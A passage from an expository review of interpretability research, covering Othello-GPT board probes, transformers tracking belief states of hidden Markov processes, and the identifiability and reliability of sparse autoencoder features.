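With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reached about 99% accuracy using 58% as many parameters as the linear one. Of the two numbers for each label, one mostly separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the current player's discs from the opponent's. The square vectors reflected the rows and columns of the board, although no token contains geometric information. Lee and colleagues could also recover the ordinary linear probes from the parts of the new probe. Edits made with the new probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several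 squares at once.

The 192 directions may therefore be by-products of a more compact code that combines separate representations of square and owner. But Lee and colleagues trained their probe on mine, yours and empty, so its success is evidence about how the network organises those labels, not whether other labels would be better.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on variants of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, a move removes trapped discs from the board, and a player can move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. Linear probes could read mine, yours and empty in every variant. When one network learned two games, vectors from one game's probe could edit the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as vectors from that game's own probe.

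All these variants give both players the same rules. A good test of whether that symmetry explains the code would be to train a network on a game in which black flips trapped discs and white deletes them. If the symmetry is the reason, labelling discs as mine and yours should be less useful in that game, and the network might store colours instead.

Researchers have also looked for more than the contents of squares. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) fed Othello-GPT three kinds of illegal move: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would have been legal on the opponent's turn. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds. The third kind is the most relevant here, because identifying such a move from the colours on the board also requires knowing whose turn it is.

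Cao and colleagues then tried to detect illegal moves without labels, using only how far the network's activity shifted from one move to the next. This worked better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.68, but the scores for legal and illegal moves overlapped heavily. They did not test whether the network uses any of these signals.

### Whether "mine" and "yours" are the network's own variables

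People invented both "black" and "white" and "mine" and "yours", and a researcher had to think of the second pair before any probe could find it. Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and contains a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between them. A researcher looking for distance would call the neuron's code nonlinear, while one looking for squared distance, which the formula for gravity uses, would call it linear.

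Some labels are better than others, even though the objection is right that a good probe score does not make a label the final description. The labels "mine" and "yours" allow the same direction to be used on every turn and explain the reversal between black's turns and white's. They also give shorter descriptions of single neurons. Nanda describes the neuron from the fifth layer as responding when one square is empty, the next is "yours" and the one after that is "mine". A description in colours needs two rules, one for each player's turn, each with an extra condition specifying the turn. The same kind of economy favoured patches over orientation as a description of V1.

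Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activity. In one of the later layers, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then checked whether the rules described what the neurons did. For each square, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell by an average of 0.062 when the first pattern made it legal and by 0.031 when the second did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group of cases and 0.8% of the second. The neurons seem to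 carry out specific rules, but the move usually remained fairly probable with them switched off, so the network must have other ways of predicting it.

These neurons could point towards a better description, in which the main variables are patterns that make a move legal, and the contents of single squares only help to define those patterns. However, the trees' inputs were which squares were mine, yours or empty, along with the latest move and the discs it flipped. The trees therefore show what the network may build from ownership, rather than an alternative to it. To compare ownership with colour more fairly, researchers could train trees of the same size on colours and whose turn it is, and see which set of trees predicts the neurons better.

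The network's late-game play is harder to explain by its internal board alone. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found that the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network might use a shortcut, such as checking whether the player's own discs surround the square. Yet editing the internal board still worked in the second half of games, reducing average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Both results could be explained if the network uses a shortcut in the early layers and later corrects the result using its internal board.

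Even the meaning of "mine" is not fully settled. Nanda and colleagues defined it by step number, with black moving at odd-numbered steps and white at even-numbered ones. But a player who has no legal move must pass, and Garg points out that the input does not mark passes. After one pass, the step number indicates the wrong player, so the "mine" and "yours" labels are swapped on every occupied square. Othello-GPT's top prediction was legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall, so the network usually adjusts somehow. Testing the probes only on positions that follow a pass could show how. If the "mine" direction still matched the step number there, the network would have to correct for the pass somewhere else, and "mine" would be a slightly wrong name for what that direction represents.

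## Networks that track beliefs about hidden causes

A list of Othello moves completely determines the board, so a network that works out the board has no uncertainty left about it. Most data leave some uncertainty about their causes. To study such cases, researchers have trained networks on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. The network receives only the sequence, but the researchers designed the process and can calculate what an ideal observer would infer at every step. This gives them a precise candidate for the latent variable z, which they can compare with the network's activity.

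### Hidden Markov models and belief states

The artificial process is usually a hidden Markov model, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of hidden states. At each step, it emits a token and then either stays in its current state or moves to another. The probabilities of the token and the next state depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

Suppose a machine has two states, A and B. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits "0". After each token, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9.

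An observer who knows these numbers can calculate a probability for each state from the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is the belief state, which is another name for the posterior over z. ("Belief" here implies nothing about opinions or awareness.) Each new token changes it in three steps:

1. Multiply the probability of each state by the probability that this state emits the new token.
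2. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to one.
3. Apply the transition probabilities, because the machine may now switch states.

If A and B start out equally likely and the first token is "1", step 1 gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B. Step 2 turns these into 0.73 and 0.27. Step 3 gives 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68 for A at the next step. A second "1" raises this to 0.78. (The clone-structured model of the hippocampus uses the same kind of update, with clones as the hidden states.)

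The same token can therefore leave the observer with quite different beliefs:

| Tokens so far | Probability of A at the next step |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 1, 1 | 0.78 |
| A long run of 1s | 0.85 |

If a unit's activity equals the probability of A, with no noise, then the latest token is only one piece of the evidence that determines its activity. A researcher who plots the activity against the latest token will find an average of 0.68 after a "1" and 0.28 after a "0", and may well call the unit a "1" detector. But the activity ranges from about 0.33 to 0.85 after a "1", and from about 0.13 to 0.60 after a "0". This spread comes from the rest of the evidence, though the researcher would probably attribute it to noise or context.

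### A fractal in a transformer's activity

With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a three-state process named Mess3, in which each state tends to produce a different token. Each new token moves the belief towards one corner, so there are three possible beliefs after one token, nine after two and 27 after three. Plotting all the possible beliefs produces a fractal, a pattern of clusters within clusters that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

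Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token of this process. They used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's beliefs from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer. The plotted predictions formed the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every input near the centre of the triangle, so regression alone does not produce the fractal.

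In the two-state machine, the probability that the next token is "1" equals 0.3 + 0.5 × the probability of A, so a linear probe that can read either probability can also read the other. Mess3 has the same property, so the network might represent only its prediction for the next token, which is what its training rewards, rather than beliefs about the hidden state.

A second process separates beliefs about the hidden state from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer who forgets it cannot predict the third. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of different inputs with the distances between the corresponding beliefs, and found an R² of 0.95. For distances between next-token predictions, R²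 was only 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions between inputs that affect later tokens but not the next one.

For this process, researchers could read the beliefs only from all the layers combined, not from any single layer.

Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task without a linear representation, so the linearity of these representations is an empirical finding. They did not test whether the trained networks use the beliefs. They suggest that the board in Othello is a belief state with no uncertainty.

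### How attention approximates the update

The ideal observer calculates each belief from the previous one, whereas attention combines information from all earlier tokens at once, as a weighted sum. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how a one-layer transformer computes beliefs despite this difference. After the attention step, they found a fractal that differed from the one for the correct beliefs. The correct fractal appeared only after the multi-layer perceptron.

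They explain the intermediate pattern with a formula in which every earlier token makes its own correction, as if it were the only token observed:

approximate belief = starting belief + sum of the corrections

In the two-state machine, a "1" raises the probability of A by 0.18 at the next step. This effect shrinks by 20% with each further step, because the machine may have switched states. After two 1s, adding the effects to the starting probability gives 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.83, while the correct probability is 0.78. After a long run of 1s, the sum reaches 1.41, which is impossible for a probability. The error comes from calculating each token's effect separately, when a second "1" should change the belief less if the first has already made A likely.

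The trained networks followed this formula closely. Attention to a token depended almost entirely on how far back it was, and fell by a constant factor per step. The token's identity determined which corner of the triangle it pulled towards. The multi-layer perceptron then bent the result into the correct shape, although Piotrowski and colleagues have no full mathematical description of how it does this.

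The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail on some processes. If a machine usually switches states, evidence that it is in state A now is evidence against A at the next step, so the corrections must alternate between positive and negative. A single head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative. On such a process, a network with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions, while a network with two heads matched the theory.

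The intermediate layer is better described as holding the sum of separate corrections, which is a different quantity from the correct belief. A researcher who probed only for the correct belief might conclude that the layer held a poor copy of it. To think of probing for the sum, the researcher would first have to work out what attention can compute. The formula fitted best when the tokens were moderately informative about the hidden state, and less well outside that range.

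### Separate beliefs about separate processes

Text and images have many causes at once, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as causes are added. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes in parallel and encoded each combination of their outputs as one of 432 tokens. The five parts are not visible in a token such as "347".

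A belief about one process consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so only two are free to vary. A joint belief about all five processes consists of 3⁵ = 243 probabilities, of which 242 are free. Because the processes are independent, five separate beliefs carry the same information with only 5 × 2 = 10 free values.

The trained transformer used the lower-dimensional representation. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activity, and beliefs about different processes lay in nearly perpendicular directions. A wider network also kept the beliefs separate, even though it had room for all 242 dimensions.

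Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This links the five beliefs, because a token that is surprising under one process is more likely to be random, so it should count for less as evidence about the other four. Ideal predictions now require more than ten numbers. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and added more only later, if at all. With about ten dimensions, their latent variables were a simplified version of the ideal observer's.

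These experiments show how networks organise information about several processes, but they cannot separate beliefs from predictions, because the belief about each of the five processes corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of that process's next output.

Processes in the world also influence one another. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) examines two processes that each receive the other's output as input, like two people in conversation. A transformer trained on both streams of tokens developed a separate representation of the belief about each process. By the end of training, linear probes recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

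Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network used these beliefs. They replaced the part of its activity that carried the belief about one process with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, then compared its next prediction with the ideal one for the altered beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching the network's normal accuracy. This is strong causal evidence that the network used its beliefs about that pair of processes, but the method did not work well for every process they tried.

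In another experiment, removing one process's tokens from the data led the networks to use more dimensions, even though they had less to predict. An ideal observer that sees both streams can keep separate beliefs about the two processes in eight dimensions. When one stream is hidden, uncertainty about one process becomes entangled with uncertainty about the other, and the observer needs about 22. In the trained networks, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in activity rose from 16 to 27 on average, and it rose in all ten comparisons. The right z for a system therefore depends on what the system can observe, even when the process behind the data stays the same.

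### Different machines that produce the same sequences

Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. These matches therefore do not prove that the networks discovered the hidden states of the machines that generated their data.

The two-state machine has an equivalent with states C and D. In the new machine, the next state depends on the token as well as the current state:

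| Current state | Token | Probability of the token | Probability that the next state is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| D | 1 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| D | 0 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

If both machines start with their two states equally likely, they produce every sequence of 0s and 1s with the same probability (apart from rounding in the table). After one "1", the probability of C is 0.73, and after two it is 0.85. The corresponding figures for A were 0.68 and 0.78. At every step, the two are related by:

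probability of A = 0.1 + 0.8 × probability of C

A linear probe that can read the belief about A can therefore read the belief about C equally well. These two beliefs are simply related, because being in C means having been in A one step earlier. The same would hold for many other pairs of states, most of which have no such simple interpretation. Models that treat an image as a sum of patches can be similarly ambiguous.

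Different machines can produce the same training data, so the data give no reason to think the network represents the researcher's machine rather than another. The sequences determine which histories call for different predictions and how much those predictions should differ. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, explain that the geometry of beliefs for the smallest possible model depends only on the sequences and is unique up to a linear transformation. A match between that geometry and a network's activity is good evidence about the distinctions the network makes, but it does not show which set of causes underlies them.

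Some processes have no finite list of hidden causes. Riechers and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and recurrent networks on a process that no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate, but that a machine with a single qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can. The ideal observer's beliefs about the qubit are points in a disc, and a linear map from the networks' activity reproduced this disc. Similarities between pairs of points matched the theory with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for a conventional approximation based on the last three tokens.

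The networks' activity consists of ordinary numbers, so they are not quantum computers. But the points in the disc are not probabilities over a finite set of hidden states. A researcher who looked for such a set could find only an approximation, which would match the network's activity poorly.

The division into separate processes has the same problem. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any two streams of tokens can be described as the output of two agents that respond to each other, so finding two separate beliefs in a network does not show that two agents produced the data. The data may also allow several divisions, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a transformer will tend to represent.

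### Belief states in language models

The processes in these experiments are very simple. Those in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer has, so any such representation must be compressed. Nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs for English, which makes it hard to say what a compressed version should look like.

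One way around this is to prompt an existing language model with the output of an artificial process. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open models with strings of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes, which are therefore unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes trained on activity from later in the strings recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

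Some of this success came from information about recent letters. Balcells and colleagues also gave the models strings in which each letter was independent of the others, so tracking a belief would not have improved predictions. For most types of process, the models' activity on these strings still predicted surprisingly well what the belief would have been. Activity on strings from the real processes predicted beliefs better in most cases, which suggests that the models tracked something beyond the last letter or two. For two of the four types of process, the activity also predicted beliefs better than the correct next-letter probabilities could.

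When Balcells and colleagues edited the beliefs over the last ten letters, the models' predictions moved towards those the new beliefs implied. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. However, a belief includes the information needed to predict the next letter, and that part alone could have caused the change. Balcells and colleagues have not established whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions, or whether the models represent some other quantity from which the beliefs can be decoded.

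These results come from language models predicting long strings of letters, a task they are rarely given. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) came closer to ordinary language by adding a hidden variable to it. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activity in one of eight directions, which formed a ring. At each token, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise changed to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents and compared its activity with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew how the documents had been made.

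The best layer gave an R² of 0.49, and a probe identified the current direction for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, scored 0.41 and 52% on the same documents. Most of the first network's score therefore comes from recognising the eight directions from the words. Only the 0.08 difference in R² suggests that it also learned which direction tends to follow which. That difference disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at tokens before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring doesn't help. Jerpelea did not edit the activity, so there is no evidence that the network used these beliefs.

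The evidence from models trained on ordinary text, with no hidden variable added, is thin. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the activity of Gemma-2-9B on web pages for groups of features arranged like the corners of a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If a group represents a true belief state, position within the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature can. Five of 13 promising groups passed this test in at least one region of the shape, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

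Only one of the five groups also had support from an intervention. Its corners seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person, and pushing the activity towards a corner changed the generated text in the expected direction 42% of the time, compared with up to 36% for the randomly assembled groups. This group also failed the prediction test in the middle of the triangle, where a belief state would represent uncertainty between the alternatives. Its best single feature predicted better there, as one would expect if the model were simply labelling the grammatical person.

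The group that did best on the prediction test passed it near the corners and in the middle, but its corners had no reliable interpretation. Levinson suggests that the group may combine several overlapping distinctions rather than represent a belief about one hidden variable. Deciding between these would require ordinary text in which the value of the hidden variable is known. Levinson regards the lack of such datasets as the main obstacle.

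## Finding a network's variables without naming them first

A probe could find "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT only after a researcher had thought of those labels. Other methods look for structure in the activity first and name it afterwards. They might avoid the problem if it comes from choosing s in advance. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which produced the features in which Levinson looked for belief states.

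### A sparse code for a network's activity

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. Its encoder turns a vector of activity, r, into a much longer list of numbers, h, most of which are zero. Its decoder uses the list to rebuild the activity:

r̂ = h₁ × (direction 1) + h₂ × (direction 2) + … + constant

Each number in h, together with its direction, is a candidate feature. For example, h₁ might be large when a text mentions San Francisco and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give in this form:

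loss = |r − r̂|² + λ × (|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises large numbers in h, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Many recent SAEs drop the second term and keep only the K largest numbers in h.

The sparse-coding model of V1 leads to the same formula. Its best guess at the patch intensities z in an image o is the one that maximises p(o|z)p(z). Suppose the prior falls exponentially with intensity, so that p(z) ∝ exp(−(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)/β). If we take the logarithm, reverse its sign and multiply by 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, the best guess is the one that minimises:

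|o − Az|² + (2σ²/β) × (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

This is the SAE's loss, with an image in place of the activity and λ = 2σ²/β. In the theory of V1, the brain uses the model to explain images, whereas an SAE is a researcher's model of a network's activity. Its h is therefore the researcher's guess at the network's latent variables, and it may be wrong.

### Rotations that no data can detect

Latent variables are "identifiable" if enough data would single them out. The states of the two-state machines in the previous section were not identifiable, because states A and B produced the same sequences as states C and D. Models that add up patches can have the same problem, depending on the prior.

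Suppose that o = Az + noise, and that each latent variable has a bell-curve prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Sums of independent bell curves are bell curves, so the inputs have a bell-curve distribution too. Its mean is zero, and its covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of pixels varies together, describes everything else about it:

covariance of o = AAᵀ + σ²I

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any rotation R has the property that RRᵀ = I. If we replace A with AR, the covariance becomes:

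(AR)(AR)ᵀ + σ²I = A(RRᵀ)Aᵀ + σ²I = AAᵀ + σ²I

The distribution of inputs has not changed, so no number of images could favour A over AR.

For example, with two pixels, the patches could be (2, 0) and (0, 1). A 45° rotation turns them into (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). Under both models, the first pixel has a variance of 4 + σ², the second has a variance of 1 + σ², and the two are uncorrelated. In the first model, each latent variable is the brightness of one pixel. In the second, one latent variable brightens both pixels, and the other darkens the first while brightening the second. The two models fit the images equally well but give quite different accounts of what causes them.

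### What a sparse prior adds

Now suppose that each patch is absent from 90% of images. Then 81% of images contain neither patch, 18% contain exactly one, and 1% contain both. If we plot each image as a point, with one axis per pixel, about 95% of the images that contain a patch lie on one of two lines through the origin, apart from noise. Each line points in the direction of one patch. The rotated model predicts lines in different directions, so we can now use the data to rule it out.

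Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a general version of this for networks. They assume that a network builds its activity from a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms, and that three conditions hold:

- The activity is always an exact weighted sum of at most K atoms.
- The atoms' directions differ enough that the activity reveals which atoms are active, and how strongly.
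- Every combination of K atoms occurs, with a full range of strengths.

The atoms are then unique, in that no other set of the same size can describe all the activity using at most K features at a time. A smaller set must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. For example, someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a pavement could save effort on most days by using a single word for both. But to describe a tree alone, they would need to combine that word with another meaning "without the pavement".

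The third condition is hard to meet. It fails when two atoms always occur together, because the data can't separate them. It also fails when one atom implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". We can then subtract some of the "animal" direction from the "dog" direction and compensate by raising the strength of "animal" whenever a dog appears. We can still tell from the data when each atom is active, but not which direction belongs to "dog".

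The data can identify the features only if the network's activity is sparse, and an SAE produces a sparse description whether or not it is. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that SAEs, probes and even causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested in the salmon's brain, some appeared to respond to emotion. A random network preserves some of the structure of its input text, so the features an SAE finds in it may describe the text rather than anything the network has learned. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

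### Whether two SAEs find the same features

Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights, learned substantially different features (cited in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*). If the features were identifiable and training always found the best solution, two SAEs trained on enough of the same network's activity would learn the same features.

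Ghosh and colleagues instead varied the amount of data used to train SAEs on the activity of Gemma-2-2B, a language model. They compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference SAE's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity well using features that another SAE would not learn.

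According to Ghosh and colleagues, later work by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that the disagreement between seeds is not simply noise. Features that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstructed activity, and they cluster in small subspaces that recur from seed to seed. For example, features from two SAEs might span the same plane within the activity but lie along different axes. This looks like the rotation problem, confined to the parts of the activity where sparsity does not determine the axes.

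Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. Their theory predicts that an SAE too small to hold every atom will still find the most common ones, so many features should survive as SAEs grow. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Common features were more likely to survive than rare ones.

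They also trained SAEs on different collections of text. Pairs of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that relies only on the covariance, the overlap never exceeded 15%. This is some evidence that sparsity picks out directions that the covariance does not determine.

SAEs may still agree partly because of the assumption they share. The two embedding models also agreed less. About 11,000 (8%) of the 131,072 features in each model's largest SAE had activity that closely followed that of a feature in the other model's SAE. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on a language model's residual stream.

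These percentages depend on what counts as a match. Peng and colleagues count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly always close to 90° apart. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three definitions of a match: two features can have similar directions, be active on the same inputs, or have similar effects on the network's output.

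Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two definitions can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activity perfectly. If one SAE has a feature for singular nouns and another has a feature for plural nouns, and both use the same "noun" direction, the features' directions match exactly but the features are never active together. Conversely, two features with perpendicular directions can always be active together if each describes a different part of the same pattern.

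They also measured how closely features match, rather than whether they match. Their method divides each feature's activity among the other SAE's features to minimize the total mismatch, with a small adjustment that spreads out the matches. In one comparison, two SAEs with different seeds each had a feature that was most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On text about families, the method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second feature's activity. The first feature resembles part of the second, so neither "the same" nor "different" describes the pair well.

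### Features that split or absorb one another

As an SAE grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, so an "animal" feature might be replaced by "dog", "cat" and "horse" features. A related problem is absorption, in which a broad feature remains but doesn't activate when a narrower one does. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" feature that fails to activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead.

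The loss function encourages the "math" feature to stop responding to texts about algebra. Suppose that "math" and "algebra" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a text about algebra contains one unit of each. Representing them with separate features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum of feature strengths, which the loss function multiplies by λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can represent the same activity with a strength of 1.41. This lowers the loss by 0.59λ and leaves the "math" feature inactive.

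Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that lost features should return once an SAE is large enough. They found examples of this, including a feature for text beginning with the letter "a". The table shows how often this feature was active for four pairs of opening letters:

| Features in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
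| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate features responded to "ab", "ap" and "as". Each feature's direction combined the direction for its pair of letters with some of the general direction for "a". The larger SAEs could also use up to 128 features at once, instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the temporary loss disappeared. So whether the network appears to have a variable for "begins with a" can depend on how many features the researcher lets the SAE use at once.

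### Missed instances and false discoveries

A feature's most active examples show what it responds to, but not what it misses. Tian and colleagues tested for misses in an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They showed a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it. (This is not the sensitivity that Pohl and colleagues define.)

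Most features responded to most of the new snippets. But of 1,347 features with clear, easily described examples, 82 responded to half or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poorly generated snippets do not seem to explain these failures. People judged 79% of the snippets that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the original snippets that had activated it, compared with 83% of the new snippets that did activate it. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, which fits with absorption.

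These figures probably describe the simpler features, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the features sampled from SAEs of this size. A developer would need to run this kind of test before relying on a "harmful request" feature to catch every harmful request.

The opposite risk is to credit a feature with a connection it doesn't have. A researcher who checks thousands of features against a label such as "positive review" will find some that match by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addressed this by giving each feature a decoy, an artificial variable with the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier then used the features and decoys together to predict whether film reviews were positive.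 A feature counted as a discovery only if the classifier relied on it clearly more than on its decoy.

Of the 512 most active features in an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, 129 passed the threshold. Enkhbayar set it so that, on average, no more than 10% of the discoveries, or about 13, should be false. This guarantee depends on treating the features' activity as if it followed a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for features that are often exactly zero.

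The test cannot establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. A feature might fail because another one carries the same information, or because it represents something unrelated to whether a review is positive. The label was the experimenter's s, and the test only measures which features help predict it.

### How the experimenter returns

An SAE produces numbered features, and someone then has to say what each one represents. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A language model receives texts on which a feature is highly active and others on which it is not, and suggests a concept that the first group shares. A language model then labels whether each of a set of new texts contains that concept, and researchers check how well the labels agree with the feature's activity.

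The name therefore depends on which texts the researcher collected and which concepts the language model proposes, and can fail in the same way as the names for neurons in BERT. Tian and colleagues saw a sign of this in early trials, when adding automatically generated descriptions to the prompt made the new snippets less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

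A convincing name does not show that a feature is reproducible. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, training on more data made features match more often but did not consistently make them easier to describe. Some SAEs trained on far less data scored higher for automated descriptions than the one trained on 500 million tokens.

### Unknown concepts and known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. They call a concept unknown if researchers could not have specified it in advance as the answer to their question, even if it is familiar once they see it.

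For known concepts, SAEs have mostly not beaten simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and those that used SAE features did no better than those that used the network's activity directly. In a test of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and further training also worked better than the SAE for making a model talk about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority.

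Peng, Movva and colleagues explain the detection results by pointing out that SAEs reconstruct activity imperfectly, so SAE features contain less information than the original activity. A researcher who has a known concept and labelled examples can train a probe on the original activity, and so has little reason to accept that loss.

However, researchers must decide what to look for before they train a probe. In one study, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines and looked for features that predicted how many readers would engage with a headline. These included protest, economic inequality, and direct requests or demands. A researcher might know all these concepts well without thinking to test them.

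This kind of success does not require the features to be the network's own variables. A finding that headlines about protest attract more readers would be about headlines, and researchers could check it by labelling headlines without the SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite research that uses SAE-like methods to study which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or finishes a poem. Its conclusions are claims about z, so they need both a good name for the feature and evidence that the network uses it.

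### The case for individual neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so they spread unrelated concepts over the same neurons. Several groups challenged this view in 2026.

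A multi-layer perceptron applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' activity would change what the network computes. Neurons therefore avoid the rotation problem that directions have. We can identify neurons from the network's design without assuming sparsity, although that doesn't guarantee that each one represents a single variable.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons give as sparse a description of activity as SAEs do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, makes a stronger claim. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4%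 are not yet understood. An automated study that Cammarata helped start in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, in an older model and with weaker tools.

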